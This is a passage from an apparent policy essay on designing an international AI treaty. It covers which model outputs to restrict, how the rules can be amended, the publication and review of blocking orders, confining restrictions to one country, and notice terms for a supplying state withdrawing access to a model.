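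A treaty could cover only outputs that are dangerous whatever the reader believes, such as instructions for a weapon. It could leave outputs that have an effect only by changing someone's mind, such as pamphlets, to national law and human rights treaties. This would exclude some real harms, such as machine-written lies spread in bulk before an election. The treaty would cover help with cyberattacks, though this is harder to classify because a description of a software flaw helps defenders as well as attackers. The exclusions are a serious drawback, but a broader treaty would have to define which political messages are dangerous, and governments have never agreed on that.

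The limit on what the treaty forbids will not last unless the treaty makes it hard to change. Scher and colleagues would put their agreement under an executive council that begins with only the United States and China, because fewer parties can change the rules faster. A limit on computing power needs quick updates as algorithms improve, but the same procedure would let two governments ban a new kind of output for the whole world. Stauffacher would have the UN's scientific panel review the threshold regularly and warns that it must not become "a vehicle for broader regulatory ambitions". Drafters could let experts adjust technical limits but require every state to ratify any new category of harm.

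### Notices, reasons and review

Older treaties have tried most of the safeguards that an AI agreement would need. States could match the disclosures that the Oversight Board wants from companies by publishing each order that blocks a model or requires it to refuse something, with the order's date and legal ground. A duty to publish would need an incentive like the telegraph refund rule. For example, a state that published nothing could lose the right to rely on the blocking clause. Any exception for security secrets could expire after a fixed time.

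A necessity test could come from the Covenant or from trade law. Trade law's procedure is more practical because the complaining state has to propose a milder measure. Blocking a whole chatbot because of one pamphlet would probably fail this test, while requiring a chatbot to refuse to help with a biological weapon would easily pass.

Who applies the test would matter a great deal. Parties to the Council of Europe's convention will meet periodically and can help settle disputes amicably, which offers little to a state with a complaint. Under the 1936 convention, only governments could take disputes to court, and none ever did. An AI treaty could let users and companies complain directly, though many governments would object. Scholefield and colleagues would rely on safety institutes. These have the right expertise for weapons, but they belong to the governments whose orders might be in question,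 so they would be a poor choice to judge political refusals.

### Keeping a restriction inside one country

The 1971 rule on satellite television accepts only the signal spillover that designers cannot avoid, and a similar rule could protect AI users in third countries. A treaty could require a company that adopts a restriction at one government's request to use the means available to confine it to that country. In practice, this would favour filtering by the user's location over training the model to refuse.

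The rule would have applied to DeepSeek, whose published weights carry Chinese restrictions to users everywhere. It would not cover a bias that a model picked up from state media in its training data, since no government requested it. Refusals to help with weapons would need an exemption, because they are supposed to apply worldwide.

To apply location filters, a company has to know where its users are, and a government could demand that information. The treaty would therefore need to forbid companies and states from handing over the location of someone whose only offence was using a banned model. The Radio Regulations do not give Starlink's users this protection.

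### Terms for withdrawing access

The American order of June 2026 gave other governments no notice. When G7 leaders met that month, SecurityWeek reported that the dispute had fuelled European distrust of American dominance in technology. Countries that depend on foreign models have a stronger interest in rules about withdrawal than in rules about blocking. The older treaties offer them little, because a state suspending a service only had to give notice.

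Finke proposes four months' notice for leaving an agreement to limit AI, because the fastest construction of a major AI data centre so far took about four months. The notice would give the other parties time to respond if a rival outside the agreement began to catch up. It would fall in the shortest third of the notice periods in 86 international agreements. Hospitals and companies that had built a foreign model into their work would also need months to replace it, though Finke was not writing about users who lose a service.

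A supplying state will reasonably insist on an exception for emergencies, because nobody would want a government to wait four months to act after learning that a model helps with weapons. The treaty could allow immediate suspension if the state told other parties why within a few days, limited the suspension to the dangerous function where possible, and accepted a review. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty similarly requires a withdrawing state to explain the extraordinary events behind its decision. Finke notes that such clauses do not prevent disputes, since the UN still does not recognise North Korea's withdrawal as legitimate.

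The shutdown mechanisms promised in the Paris Call make these terms more urgent, because a company that can switch off a dangerous model can also cut off a country's access to it, either on its own initiative or on its government's orders.

The United States would gain little from promising notice unless it received something in return. Stauffacher suggests a deal like the one in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in which countries accept safety duties and get access to peaceful technology. He warns that many poorer countries think the nuclear powers never fully kept their side of the bargain, so access would have to be "real, funded, and early". He also wants development banks to pay for open models such as Switzerland's Apertus. A country that has downloaded Apertus does not need notice, because nobody can switch off its copy. But nobody could withdraw the model if it turned out to help with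 weapons either, so governments would have to test open models for that ability before paying to distribute them.
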